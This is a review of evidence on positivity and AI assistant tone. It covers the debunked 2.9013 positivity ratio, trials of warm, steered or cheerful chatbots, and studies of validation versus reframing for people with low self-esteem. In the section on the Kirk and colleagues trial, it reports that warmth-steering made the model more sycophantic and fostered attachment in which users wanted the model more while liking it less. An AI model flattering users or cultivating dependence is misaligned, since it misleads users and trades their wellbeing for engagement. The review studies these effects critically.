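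Nick Brown, then a graduate student at the University of East London, doubted the claims. According to Retraction Watch's *Fredrickson-Losada “positivity ratio” paper partially withdrawn*, he contacted Alan Sokal, the physicist who had published a hoax paper in a cultural studies journal in 1996. Brown, Sokal and the psychologist Harris Friedman set out the flaws in the mathematics in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* (2013).

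#### Equations for a heated fluid

A differential equation describes how fast something is changing, given its present state. A bank balance x with continuously compounded interest, for example, follows dx/dt = rx, where r is the interest rate, so a larger balance grows faster. Losada borrowed three linked equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection, the circulation of a heated fluid:

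- dX/dt = σ(Y − X)
- dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ
- dZ/dt = XY − bZ

In Lorenz's model, X, Y and Z describe the fluid's motion and temperature differences, r measures roughly how strongly the fluid tends to circulate, and σ and b are constants. Losada redefined X as the balance between asking questions and arguing a case, Y as the balance between attention to others and to oneself, and Z as the ratio of positive to negative talk. He set r to the number of strong correlations between team members' behaviour, which averaged 32 in high-performing teams, 22 in medium ones and 18 in low ones.

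Brown and colleagues say that before using equations like these, a researcher must define quantities that change smoothly and give reasons to think that outside influences and chance matter little, that the rate of change depends only on the present, and that these particular equations are the right ones. Losada established almost none of this. If the rate of change in a meeting depended only on the present, people's reactions wouldn't depend on anything they remembered from five minutes earlier.

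Losada also published no record of X, Y and Z changing during a real meeting. The butterfly-shaped plots in the 2005 paper were computer simulations of the fluid equations, though they supposedly came from the teams' data. In Losada's simulation of a high-performing team, the ratio of positive to negative talk swings repeatedly between about 10 and 50, which would be very strange in a real meeting.

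#### Where 2.9013 came from

Losada used σ = 10 and b = 8/3, the values in Lorenz's paper. With these values, steady circulation in the model becomes unstable when r exceeds σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1), or about 24.74. Fredrickson and Losada equated the chaotic behaviour beyond this point with flourishing. To turn r into an emotional ratio, they used a formula from an earlier paper by Losada and Emily Heaphy:

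P/N = (r − i − 1)/b

Here P/N is the ratio of positive to negative, and i is 16, the value at which Losada started the simulation. The ratio is (24.74 − 17) × 3/8, or about 2.90.

Nothing about human beings determines these constants. Lorenz took σ = 10 from Barry Saltzman, a geophysicist who chose it in 1962 as a convenient illustration. Brown and colleagues joke that he might have chosen 16 if people had eight fingers on each hand. Including the starting value is even stranger, because it has no effect on the long-run chaotic pattern of this kind of simulation. The table gives the "critical" ratio for other choices, with b left at 8/3. The result for σ = 16 is from Brown and colleagues, and the last two rows apply the same formula.

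| σ | Starting value i | "Critical" ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 2.90 |
| 16 | 16 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.15 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.40 |

The upper limit of 11.6346 depends on a further mistake. Chaotic and regular behaviour alternate until r is at least about 200, but Fredrickson and Losada apparently assumed that chaos stops for good when r reaches about 48. If the theory were right, people would flourish at some high ratios, languish at slightly higher ones, and then flourish again.

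#### The retraction and the reply

Fredrickson and Losada then issued a correction that withdrew the mathematical model and the predictions based on it, but not the rest of the paper. Retraction Watch's *“Positivity ratio” research now subject to an expression of concern* reported that a journal later published such a notice about another of the three papers behind the ratio.

Losada chose not to respond in the journal. Fredrickson (2013), in *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, did not defend the mathematics and said she had "neither the expertise nor the insight" to do so alone. But she argued that the data still supported a simpler claim, "higher is better, within bounds". She also thought a possible tipping point deserved further testing.

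Her main evidence came from two groups of students who had reported their emotions every day for 28 days. The flourishing students had an average ratio of 3.2 in one group and 3.4 in the other, while the remaining students averaged 2.3 and 2.1. The supposed threshold of 2.9 lies between the averages in both groups, but this doesn't confirm it, because a smooth relationship with no threshold could produce the same averages. Sorting students into only two categories removes the information needed to detect a jump.

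Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014), in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, used the published statistics to estimate how widely the students' ratios were spread. If the ratios followed bell curves, about 36% of the students who were not flourishing were above 2.9013, and roughly 40% of the flourishing students were below it. A sharp threshold should have separated the two groups much better. The estimate is rough, but nobody can improve on it, because Fredrickson told them that the raw data no longer exist.

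Fredrickson's broader claim has more support. Brown and colleagues never disputed that people who are doing well tend to have higher ratios. Fredrickson also cited evidence that too much positivity may be a disadvantage. Among 595 retail employees in Portugal, supervisors' ratings of creativity peaked at a ratio of about 3.6 and fell at higher ratios. Studies of cancer patients and of hospital staff exposed to missile attacks found that the relationship between the ratio and functioning changed direction at around 3.

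Some of that curvature comes from using a ratio. A person with nine positive emotions and one negative has a ratio of 9. If one of the positive emotions is replaced with a negative one, the ratio falls to 4, although the positive share only drops from 90% to 80%. When Brown and colleagues reanalysed the Portuguese data using the share instead of the ratio, the curve became almost straight. They also cited a study of 239 adults in which mental health kept improving up to the highest average ratios observed, which were 4.3 among young adults and 26.7 among older ones. These studies don't agree on a best ratio, and there is little reason to expect one ratio to suit students, pensioners and hospital staff under fire.

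### No target ratio for an assistant

Even if people's emotional ratios were reliably linked to their wellbeing, a developer still wouldn't know from that how to write replies. Most of this research compares different people. In their reply to comments on the 2013 paper, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) credit Carol Nickerson with stressing that such comparisons differ from following one person over time. Happy people may have more positive emotions than unhappy people, but adding positive emotions to an unhappy person's day won't necessarily make her equally happy. Fredrickson also cites research by John Gottman in which successful marriages had ratios of about 5 to 1 and failing ones about 1 to 1. But couples who get on well have more good things to say to each other, so the ratio could be a result of a good marriage rather than its cause.

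The emotions a person feels are also different from the statements she reads. No evidence here supports any target ratio of positive to negative statements in an assistant's replies, including 3 to 1 or 5 to 1.

A target would also distort the replies. If an assistant checks a programmer's code and finds six bugs, a 3-to-1 rule would require it to add eighteen compliments or leave out some of the bugs. The rule would favour the wrong reply to the student who failed her exam. "Failing again hurts, and it makes sense that you dread telling them" would probably count as negative, while "Don't worry, you've got this!" would count as positive.

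## From exercises to conversation: trials of positive and warm AI

Several experiments since 2025 have measured how people feel after talking to an AI model, so they test the effects of its positivity more directly than research on happiness exercises does. Two of them followed people for four weeks. A warm model seems to lift people's mood slightly just after a chat, but the lift shrinks with repetition, and after a month people's emotional health is no better. None of the experiments varied cheerfulness on its own, so how far each result applies to an upbeat tone depends on what the researchers changed.

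### Chatting compared with journaling

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared people who chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4 with people who wrote about the same topics alone. The 334 people in the chat group each had three conversations of about five minutes. The 193 people in the journaling group wrote for about a minute on every topic. Some topics were pleasant, such as gratitude or a perfect day, and others painful, such as guilt or hurt feelings. After each conversation or journal entry, people answered "How happy are you right now?" on a scale from 0 to 100.

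People were happier after chatting than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics that the groups shared. The gap was widest on the painful ones. Heffner and colleagues ranked the topics by how happy people were after journaling about them, and fitted a line to each group's ratings, adjusting for age, gender, education and symptoms of depression. Their published coefficients give these predictions for a woman who is average in the other respects:

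| Topic | Happiness after journaling | Happiness after chatting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude (happiest topic) | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Hurt feelings (unhappiest topic) | 42 | 60 | 18 |

An 18-point difference is large, since it takes a person from the unhappy half of the scale to the happy half, but the chatbot may not have caused all of it. Heffner and colleagues randomised the topics, but they don't describe randomly assigning people to chat or journal. They recruited the two groups separately and gave them different opening questionnaires. The chat group was older than the journaling group (45 on average, against 37) and had a smaller share of female participants (43%, against 62%). The researchers also dropped 13% of the people who started in the chat group, because they didn't finish all three conversations or gave the same rating every time, but dropped only 4% of the journaling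 group. If some people gave up because they disliked the chatbot, the remaining chatters would look happier than the full group.

Heffner and colleagues addressed part of this concern well. They compared the journal entries with each chatter's first message, written before the chatter had seen anything from the chatbot. The two sets were about equally long and equally positive or negative. This suggests that the groups approached the task similarly, although two people can describe the same insult in the same words and feel quite differently about it.

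The difference in timing is harder to dismiss, because journalers rated their happiness about a minute after they began describing a painful event, while chatters rated theirs about five minutes after. Most people probably feel worse one minute after recalling a deep hurt than five minutes after, whatever they do in between. A minute of journaling is also a weak comparison. Heffner and colleagues note that therapeutic journaling usually takes long practice to help, so their comparison is more like the exercise trials that used a waiting list than those that used another activity.

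Everyone in the chat group got the same tone, set by hidden instructions that told GPT-4 to be "empathic and therapeutic" and to get people to explore their emotions more deeply. Attention, good questions and distraction could all have made people happier, and a plain-spoken chatbot that asked the same questions might have done just as well. The study also measured momentary mood, and Heffner and colleagues say they don't know whether such conversations change wellbeing in the long run.

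### Whether users caught the chatbot's mood

The chats do give an unusually detailed record of tone. Heffner and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-4 score the messages from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases, but it also followed the user's mood. The line that best fits the conversations is:

chatbot's tone = 3.90 + 0.59 × user's tone

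For a gloomy user at 2, this gives a chatbot at about 5.1, and for a happy user at 8, a chatbot at about 8.6. So the chatbot wasn't consistently upbeat, and it answered sad messages in a nearly neutral tone. Its advantage over journaling was generally biggest in the conversations where it was least cheerful.

Users' tone then moved towards the chatbot's. On negative topics, users' messages became 0.94 points more positive with each exchange, and the chatbot's became 0.82 points more positive. This looks like *emotional contagion*, which means taking on an emotion that someone else expresses. The chatbot's tone in one message predicted the user's tone in the next, even after Heffner and colleagues allowed for the tone of the user's previous message. The chatbot's relative influence was stronger on negative topics, where its tone accounted for 69% of the variation the analysis could explain,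 compared with 46% on positive topics.

This pattern could also arise without contagion. When a researcher asks someone to describe a low point, the first message has to start low, and the next will probably be less bleak because the worst part is over. On positive topics, people's tone fell by 0.37 points per exchange while the chatbot's stayed level. Contagion from an upbeat chatbot shouldn't, by itself, have lowered their tone. It looks as if conversations drift towards the middle whether they start high or low, with some contagion as well.

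A chatbot's questions also affect how positive a user's messages sound. If it asks the student who failed her exam about people who have helped her through hard times, she may write about a loyal friend, and that message will score as positive even if she still dreads going home.

The chatbot's tone was modestly linked to how people felt. When Heffner and colleagues analyzed the user's and the chatbot's tone together, each extra point of positivity from the chatbot was associated with 0.94 more points of happiness on the 100-point scale. Even if that link were entirely causal, moving a chatbot from a neutral 5 to an upbeat 8 would raise happiness by less than three points.

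#### The prediction error model

Heffner and colleagues explain the happiness gain with an idea from experiments on rewards. In those experiments, people's happiness from minute to minute depends less on what they win than on whether they win more than they expected. Heffner and colleagues put the tone of the user's own messages in place of the winnings. A *sentiment prediction error* is the tone of a message minus the tone that one would expect. For the first message, they set the expected tone at 5, the neutral midpoint. For every later message, they used the tone of the first. Their model is then:

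happiness = constant + 2.20 × first error + 0.55 × average middle error + 0.97 × last error

Suppose someone writes three messages that score 2, 4 and 6. The errors are −3, +2 and +4, which contribute −6.6 + 1.1 + 3.9, or about −1.6 points. Someone who starts at 2 and stays there gets −6.6, so in the model, the upward drift adds about five points of happiness. A journal entry has only a first error, because nobody replies to it. When Heffner and colleagues applied the weights from the chats to the journalers, the model's predictions correlated with the journalers' average happiness at r = 0.47, a respectable result for data the model had never been fitted to.

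The model's name suggests that people feel better because a conversation turns out better than they expected. The equation can't show that. Nobody asked the participants what they expected, and because every later error subtracts the tone of the first message, one can multiply out the brackets and collect the terms:

happiness = new constant + 0.68 × first message + 0.55 × middle messages + 0.97 × last message

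For any conversation of three or more messages, this makes exactly the same predictions without using expectations. It amounts to the finding that people who write more positive messages, particularly at the end, report being happier. Heffner and colleagues did test their model against an alternative, but the alternative also used prediction errors and differed only in weighting them equally. Both models' predictions for a single conversation were typically off by about 23 points out of 100.

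### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, solved most of these problems. They randomly assigned people to models with different manners and followed them for a month.

They varied *relationship-seeking*, which covers signs of a human-like personality and attempts to build a bond with the user. They made about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a formal, distant one, and used them to train a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. Adding the vector makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the distant reply more likely. A multiplier, λ, sets how strongly the vector is applied. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where −1 is the coldest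 setting, 0 leaves the model unchanged, and 1 adds the full vector.

Written instructions would have been a simpler way to change the model's manner, but users can override them, and in a month-long trial some participants would certainly have asked the model to change its style. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who did this partway through a conversation. Models that relied on instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point.

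The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Each kept the same version of the model throughout and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and half to debate UK policy. They gave half the participants a model that remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

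The table compares the two warm versions of the model with the two cold ones. The first six rows are points on scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Mood after a chat | +2.5 |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 |
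| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 (could be chance) |

#### A small lift that faded

Only the people who discussed emotional matters rated their mood, just before and just after each chat. Warm models left them 2.5 points happier than cold models did (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.7). If the ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the effect size (d) would be about 0.13. The comparison is with a cold chatbot, so it doesn't show whether talking to a warm one is better than talking to nobody.

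Mood after warm chats then fell by 0.12 points per session, while mood after cold chats fell by 0.04, a decline that could be due to chance. As a rough estimate, assuming both declines were linear, the advantage of warmth shrank from about 3.3 points in the first session to about 1.8 in the twentieth.

The fading is clearer in how engaging people found the model. Warm models scored 11 points higher than cold ones in the first session and 4 points higher by the twentieth. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm models, and the other half from people growing to like the cold ones. People rated the warm and cold models about equally helpful throughout.

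Kirk and colleagues measured emotional health by combining questionnaires on wellbeing, depression and anxiety with some questions about loneliness. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This is far more informative than a null result from a small study, because the interval excludes effects larger than 0.05, a quarter of the best single guess for happiness exercises (0.2). It doesn't exclude an effect as small as 0.02 in either direction.

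The result also counts against the idea that tiny lifts add up because people use assistants so often. Over about twenty conversations, the lifts got smaller, and the questionnaires showed no lasting effect. The lifts might still add up for people who consult an assistant many times a day for years, but nobody has shown this.

The subject of the conversations made a small difference. After a month, people who discussed their emotions had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed their emotions were no worse off, and those who debated policy were slightly better off. This comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to one session or twenty. It suggests that talking to the model about feelings did no harm but took up time that people could have spent on something more useful,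 such as debating policy.

#### Wanting the model without liking it

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between *liking* something (getting pleasure from it) and *wanting* it (feeling driven to return to it). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy.

Warm models increased several signs of wanting. People who used them were sadder when the week's chats ended, relied on them slightly more, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100. Over the four weeks, users of every version of the model became sadder at parting and felt less understood by it, and both changes were fastest with the warm versions. In a good friendship, one would expect people to feel more understood as they grew more attached.

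At the end, participants could either leave at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the model. Since they earned the same either way, this measured attachment without relying on what people said about themselves. Some 44% chose to say goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. Warm and cold models didn't differ on average, however, because the coldest version also got many goodbyes. (Of the people who said goodbye to it, 16% felt worse about the model afterwards, about five times the rate for the other versions.)

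Kirk and colleagues sorted people by whether their liking and wanting of the model rose or fell over the month. About 23% wanted the model more while liking it less. This share was about 4.3 percentage points higher with warm models than with cold ones, or about one more person for every 23 who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one. Comparing people who had emotional conversations with a warm model to people who had policy debates with a cold one, the difference was one more person for every 11.

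The figure of one in 23 isn't a rate of addiction, because the sorting used only the direction of each change. A person whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone who is badly hooked. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access. The test for the figure was one-sided, with a p-value of 0.025, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that warm models made people sadder to stop. It is still a reason to track attachment separately from satisfaction, because a company could easily take more frequent use as proof that users were enjoying themselves.

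#### Moderate warmth had the strongest pull

People found the model most engaging at λ = 0.5. At that dose they also became most attached to it, were most likely to see it as a friend, and most wanted AI companionship in future. These effects were weaker at λ = 1, the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that people feel at robots that look almost human. A program that talks about its childhood or gushes over every message may go beyond what people will accept from a machine. Incoherent writing is an unlikely explanation, because 297 people in an earlier test saw little loss of coherence at that setting. The study tested only five doses, so the true peak could be anywhere between the unsteered model and the warmest one.

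Commercial assistants may be approaching that peak. Kirk and colleagues had a language model rate 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama with λ set to 0.28.

Training on ratings could be one cause, since raters judge a warm model when they first meet it, when its lead in engagement is 11 points rather than the later 4. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data concerned only agreement, but here people preferred the friendlier model at first, though friendliness isn't quite the same as cheer.

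### Why relationship-seeking is only a proxy for cheerfulness

Kirk and colleagues' vector added humour, a personality, displays of emotion, claims to have lived through things, personal confidences and signs of caring about the user, all at once. Few of these have to be cheerful. For example, "I've had nights like that too, and I remember how long they felt" claims a human experience and invites closeness, but its mood is sombre. A reply can also be cheerful but impersonal, such as "Great question! You're going to smash this!"

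To check that the vector worked, people rated the model on six scales: unsociable to sociable, insensitive to sensitive, cold to warm, impersonal to personal, robot-like to human-like, and tool to friend. None of the scales ran from gloomy to cheerful. A warmer model may well have sounded happier too, but nobody measured how much happier.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic in automated tests, which is one way warmth can reduce accuracy. Some of the extra 2.5 points of mood could therefore have come from the model agreeing with users. An upbeat assistant that didn't flatter them might improve their mood less.

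Some of these findings probably apply to cheerful assistants more than others. Friendly and cheerful remarks are both pleasant to read, so it's a fair guess that cheerfulness also lifts mood slightly and that the effect fades. Attachment seems to depend more on the model acting as if it has feelings and a past, which a cheerful assistant doesn't have to do. The increase in attachment may therefore overstate the risk from an assistant that is merely enthusiastic. The most useful result for choosing a tone is that a month of daily friendliness didn't improve people's emotional health, which suggests that a cheerful tone probably wouldn't either.

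The results also may not apply to ordinary use of today's assistants. The participants were paid, and researchers chose the model's manner for them. Llama-3.1-70B was already much smaller than the best models when the trial ran in spring 2025. Today's assistants hold far better conversations, which could make warmth more beneficial, more habit-forming, or both.

### A happier voice

The long trial that came closest to varying cheerfulness was a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an "engaging" voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The engaging voice sounded happier and used more positive words than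 the neutral one, according to automated scoring of speech and text.

None of this made a significant difference to loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. An earlier version of the paper reported that the engaging voice led to better outcomes than text, and readers may still come across that claim, but the revised results don't support it.

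The engaging voice differed from the neutral one in more than cheerfulness. By Fang and colleagues' automated count, 43% of its messages were empathetic, compared with 29% for the neutral voice, and people used it more for small talk and less for factual questions. If outcomes had differed between the voices, one couldn't have attributed this to cheerfulness alone. The absence of a difference is easier to interpret, unless the effects of these features cancelled each other out. But the trial had fewer than half as many people as the one by Kirk and colleagues, split between three ways of talking to the chatbot, so it could have missed a small effect. Also, neither happiness nor depression was among its four main outcomes.

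People revealed more facts and thoughts about themselves to the happier voice than to the neutral one, but not more feelings. They were about as likely to share their problems with either voice. An assistant's cheerfulness doesn't seem to spread automatically to users by emotional contagion, even when they can hear it.

The time participants spent with the chatbot predicted their outcomes better than the version they used. Those who spent more time with it had worse outcomes in every condition. Heavy use may be harmful, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. The trial can't separate these explanations because participants decided how long to talk.

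Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied the same 981 people and found a slower change. Over the month, daily chats moved people towards preferring an AI to a human for talking about personal issues, but only when the conversations had turned personal. A cheerful assistant that answers only spreadsheet questions is therefore unlikely to have the same effect.

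Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments on how people experience support. People recalled a recent emotional event, said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human, and were then randomly assigned to chat with one or the other for five minutes. The AI and the human listeners were both told to be supportive and empathetic. People who preferred the AI rated its support higher than a human's, but people who preferred a human did not. Earlier studies of short empathetic replies had found an average advantage for AI of d = 0.55, but most didn't tell people who had written the replies or let them choose. The comfort people take from a kind message apparently depends partly on whether they want to hear from the sender. A cheerful tone could likewise please people who choose it and do little for everyone else, although these experiments varied the partner and not the tone.

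### Smaller trials of empathy and structured help

Companies can't tell whether an assistant's manner improves users' mood just by asking them how they feel before and after a chat. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of chatbots for managing stress, compared a chatbot that used data from people's wearable devices with a control chatbot that did not. People felt better and calmer after talking to either one, and the average improvement was, if anything, slightly larger with the control. Without the control, using the wearable data would have looked effective. Both chatbots guided people through some reflection and brief skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that teaches ways of handling strong emotions. That shared content may explain the improvement, or people may simply have calmed down in the time it took.

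Adding emotional language to every message can make a chatbot less pleasant. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a pilot study of chatbots that coach people to be more physically active. The version without empathy had higher median ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction. The empathetic version expressed empathy in every message, which made its replies longer and probably less natural. A pilot's ratings are weak evidence, and participants' impressions varied so much that some found every version friendly and even empathetic. Still, the result is relevant to upbeat assistants because constant empathy is similar to constant encouragement. A student who asks four quick questions about resit dates may not want her feelings validated in every reply.

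The most encouraging result comes from *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), in which people had one session with a chatbot that helped them re-examine their beliefs about a relationship that had ended. Their distress was still lower a week later. About 62% reported a sudden insight during the session, compared with 19% of a control group. This is a kind of positive reframing, but the person has to take part in it, so the session is more like the happiness exercises than like an upbeat tone. The study also shares a weakness with many trials of those exercises. The control group only filled in a survey, so the difference between the groups includes any benefit of simply having a conversation.

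## Depressed users and users with low self-esteem: when encouragement backfires

The trials of warm chatbots reported averages, and an average close to zero can hide a group who do worse. Warnings about cheerfulness usually mention two such groups. People with low *self-esteem* have a poor overall opinion of themselves, which tends to be stable for years. People with *depression* have a lasting low mood or have lost interest in things they used to enjoy, usually with other symptoms. Many people belong to both groups, but the evidence on each is different.

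In the best-known experiments, positive statements made people with low self-esteem feel worse, but other researchers repeated the work with more people and found no such effect. There is better evidence that people with low self-esteem resist other people's attempts to cheer them up. Depressed people often benefit less from happy memories than others, but treatments built on positive activities seem to help them about as much as other treatments. All this evidence concerns what people tell themselves or each other, so it applies to an assistant's tone only by analogy.

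### "I'm a lovable person"

Self-help books often advise readers to repeat flattering sentences about themselves. In *Positive self-statements* (2009), Wood, Perunovic and Lee confirmed through a survey that people often do this and believe it works. In one experiment, they had some participants repeat "I'm a lovable person" and others not. In the other, some participants focused on how the sentence was true of them, and others on how it was both true and not true.

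Participants with low self-esteem felt worse if they had repeated the sentence or focused only on how it was true. Participants with high self-esteem felt slightly better. Wood and colleagues concluded that such statements may backfire for the people who "need" them most.

The comparison in the second experiment is more useful for judging an assistant's tone. Both groups thought about the same flattering sentence, and people with low self-esteem did better when they could also think about ways it was false. Perhaps someone who doubts that she is lovable, and has to look only for reasons she is, finds few and takes that as confirmation of her doubt. If so, the problem is more that the exercise was one-sided than that it was positive.

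However, the samples were small, and some of the important differences were only marginally significant, so they could easily be due to chance. If there was a real effect, it was probably smaller than the published one, because small studies tend to overestimate effects.

Flynn and Bordieri (2020) tested the claim twice more in *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*. In the first test, they randomly assigned about 225 people to use either a positive affirmation or no statement. The groups didn't differ afterwards in mood or in how they felt about themselves at that moment, and people's usual level of self-esteem made no difference. So they found neither the harm to people with low self-esteem nor the benefit to people with high self-esteem.

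Their second study, with 237 people, is weaker evidence against the original finding. It compared affirmations with writing about one's values and found no differences in mood, self-esteem or progress on a goal. But it had no group that did neither task, so we can't tell whether both tasks helped, both did harm or neither had any effect.

The first test is evidence against a large backfire effect, but it could have missed a harm of d = 0.2, which is as large as the benefit expected from a typical happiness exercise. If half of the 225 people counted as having low self-esteem, each group included about 56 of them. An experiment with 56 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a d of about 0.53. If it found an effect of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.37 to 0.37.

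Fraser (2026), in *The complex science of positive affirmations, and why they occasionally backfire*, writes that recent studies have failed to replicate the original finding. She also describes a 2025 review of 67 studies, in which affirmations had a small positive effect on how people saw themselves and connected with others. In another 2025 study, adults with symptoms of depression wrote their own affirmations twice a day. After 15 days, they reported better self-esteem than people who hadn't. The 2009 results would have predicted the opposite, since depressed people often think badly of themselves. The gain may have come from participants expecting to improve, but there was no sign of harm.

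Positive statements may make some people with low self-esteem feel a little worse, especially if the statements leave no room for doubt, but the 2009 result is not settled enough to design an assistant around.

### When someone else does the cheering up

An assistant's encouragement comes from outside the user, so studies of what people say to each other are a closer parallel. The closest is a set of six studies from 2014 by the psychologist Denise Marigold and her colleagues, which compared positive reframing with "negative validation", meaning validation of a negative feeling. The New York Times' *When Negativity Is What We Need* quotes examples of reframing ("That's not so bad" and "at least you learned something") and of validation ("That really sucks" and "you must have had a hard time dealing with that").

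The first three studies looked at the person receiving support. Participants in one read hypothetical scenarios, in another they talked to someone secretly working for the researchers, and in the third they described support they had recently received in real life. People with low self-esteem were less receptive to reframing than people with high self-esteem, but the two groups were equally receptive to validation.

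The agreement between the methods is reassuring because they have different weaknesses. People may misjudge how they would react to an imaginary conversation, staged conversations are artificial, and people's memories of support depend on their mood when they recall it. The result for validation is also important because if people with low self-esteem disliked all support, they should have been less receptive to both kinds.

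The other three studies were about the person giving support. Participants had some idea that reframing would be less useful to someone with low self-esteem, but they intended to offer it just as much. When real friends talked, people offered reframing equally to friends with low and high self-esteem, but were less likely to offer validation to those with low self-esteem. Those friends were less accepting of the support, and the people who gave it then felt worse about the conversation, themselves and the friendship.

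Kelly, in *Don't Try to Cheer Me Up, Man*, puts the total at about 1,000 participants aged 18 to 30, many more than the affirmation experiments had. Kelly also quotes Marigold as saying that well-meant reframing is "really alienating" for people with low self-esteem, who feel that others don't understand their problems or accept their feelings.

The word "backfires" slightly overstates these results. Participants with low self-esteem were less receptive to reframing than participants with high self-esteem, but the studies don't show that reframing left them worse off than silence would have, or that it affected them beyond the conversation. The studies suggest that if the student who failed her exam has low self-esteem, "Don't worry, you've got this!" will probably have little effect on her, while she will be about as receptive to "Failing again hurts" as anyone else would be.

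#### Most people prefer validation at first

A preference for validation isn't limited to people with low self-esteem. *One size does not fit all* (2023) reports two experiments, with 50 and 268 people, in which participants shared personal experiences and received different kinds of feedback. They found validation the most comforting and liked it best. The larger experiment also compared three kinds of reframing: pointing out that things change over time, focusing on the bright side, and considering other people's perspectives. Only pointing out that things change seemed as helpful as validation. If it's true, "This won't feel so raw in a month" may therefore be safer to write than "Look on the bright side".

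Validation seems to preserve positive emotions more than it increases them. Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* (2020) describes a study in which people told researchers about something that had made them angry. Their positive emotions declined when the researchers showed no understanding of the anger, but held steady when the researchers validated it.

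The preference may be especially strong when the bad event was an injustice. Caceros, Campos-Ordóñez and colleagues (2025), in *Responsive Social Support to Disclosures of Racial Discrimination*, asked young people of colour in Canada to recall an experience of racism and imagine telling a friend about it. In their first study, 430 participants rated validation as more helpful than reframing. In the second, 651 participants imagined either a reframing or a validating reply. Those who imagined reframing felt worse overall, felt less supported and expected to dwell on the event more. The gap in perceived support was wider when people were more certain that the event was about race. An optimistic reading can easily sound like a denial that the event was racist. Presumably, it can also sound like a denial of the bullying when a user writes to an assistant about a bullying manager.

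This evidence is limited because participants in the Canadian studies only imagined the replies, and the other studies mostly measured immediate comfort. A person could find validation soothing every evening and still never deal with the problem. Caceros and colleagues' result on rumination is mild evidence against that worry, but these studies didn't follow people long enough to settle it.

### Why kind words can fail

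The best-developed explanation is *self-verification* theory, which the psychologist William Swann introduced in 1983. According to the theory, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if their view of themselves is negative. Ashokkumar and Swann argue in *The Saboteur Within* that a stable view of oneself helps people predict how others will behave and know how to act towards them. Praise that contradicts that view is pleasant but also unsettling.

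In one experiment, researchers recorded people thinking aloud while they chose between two conversation partners, one who had evaluated them favourably and one who had not. People with negative self-views liked the favourable evaluation at first, then grew suspicious of it. One said that it "sounds good" but that the critical evaluator "seems to know more about me". People with negative self-views tended to choose the critic.

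Follow-up experiments gave people less chance to think, either by hurrying them or by having them rehearse a phone number while they chose. People then picked the flattering partner regardless of what they thought of themselves. Comparing a remark with what one believes about oneself takes somewhat longer than noticing that it is positive.

If the same thing happens with assistants, quick ratings will miss it. Someone with low self-esteem might read "You're clearly a gifted writer!", click the thumbs-up, and a minute later feel that the assistant would write that to anyone, but the company would record only the click. Nobody has shown this for AI replies, but researchers could easily test it by asking users for a second rating after a delay.

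Ashokkumar and Swann also cite an experiment in which people with negative self-views showed signs of feeling threatened, in their blood pressure, posture and facial expressions, when they received positive feedback. Negative feedback produced a pattern that usually accompanies readiness to engage with something. People with positive self-views showed the reverse. In two other studies, married people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought highly of them, though this is only a correlation.

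Some other findings are hard for the theory to explain. In *More Than Words*, Marigold, Holmes and Ross point out that people with low self-esteem report wanting their partners to see them much more positively than they see themselves. Ashokkumar and Swann acknowledge that people who are dating prefer partners who think well of them, whatever their view of themselves. The preference for an accurate critic shows up in marriage. It isn't obvious whether a chat with an assistant resembles dating, marriage or neither.

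#### Two rival explanations

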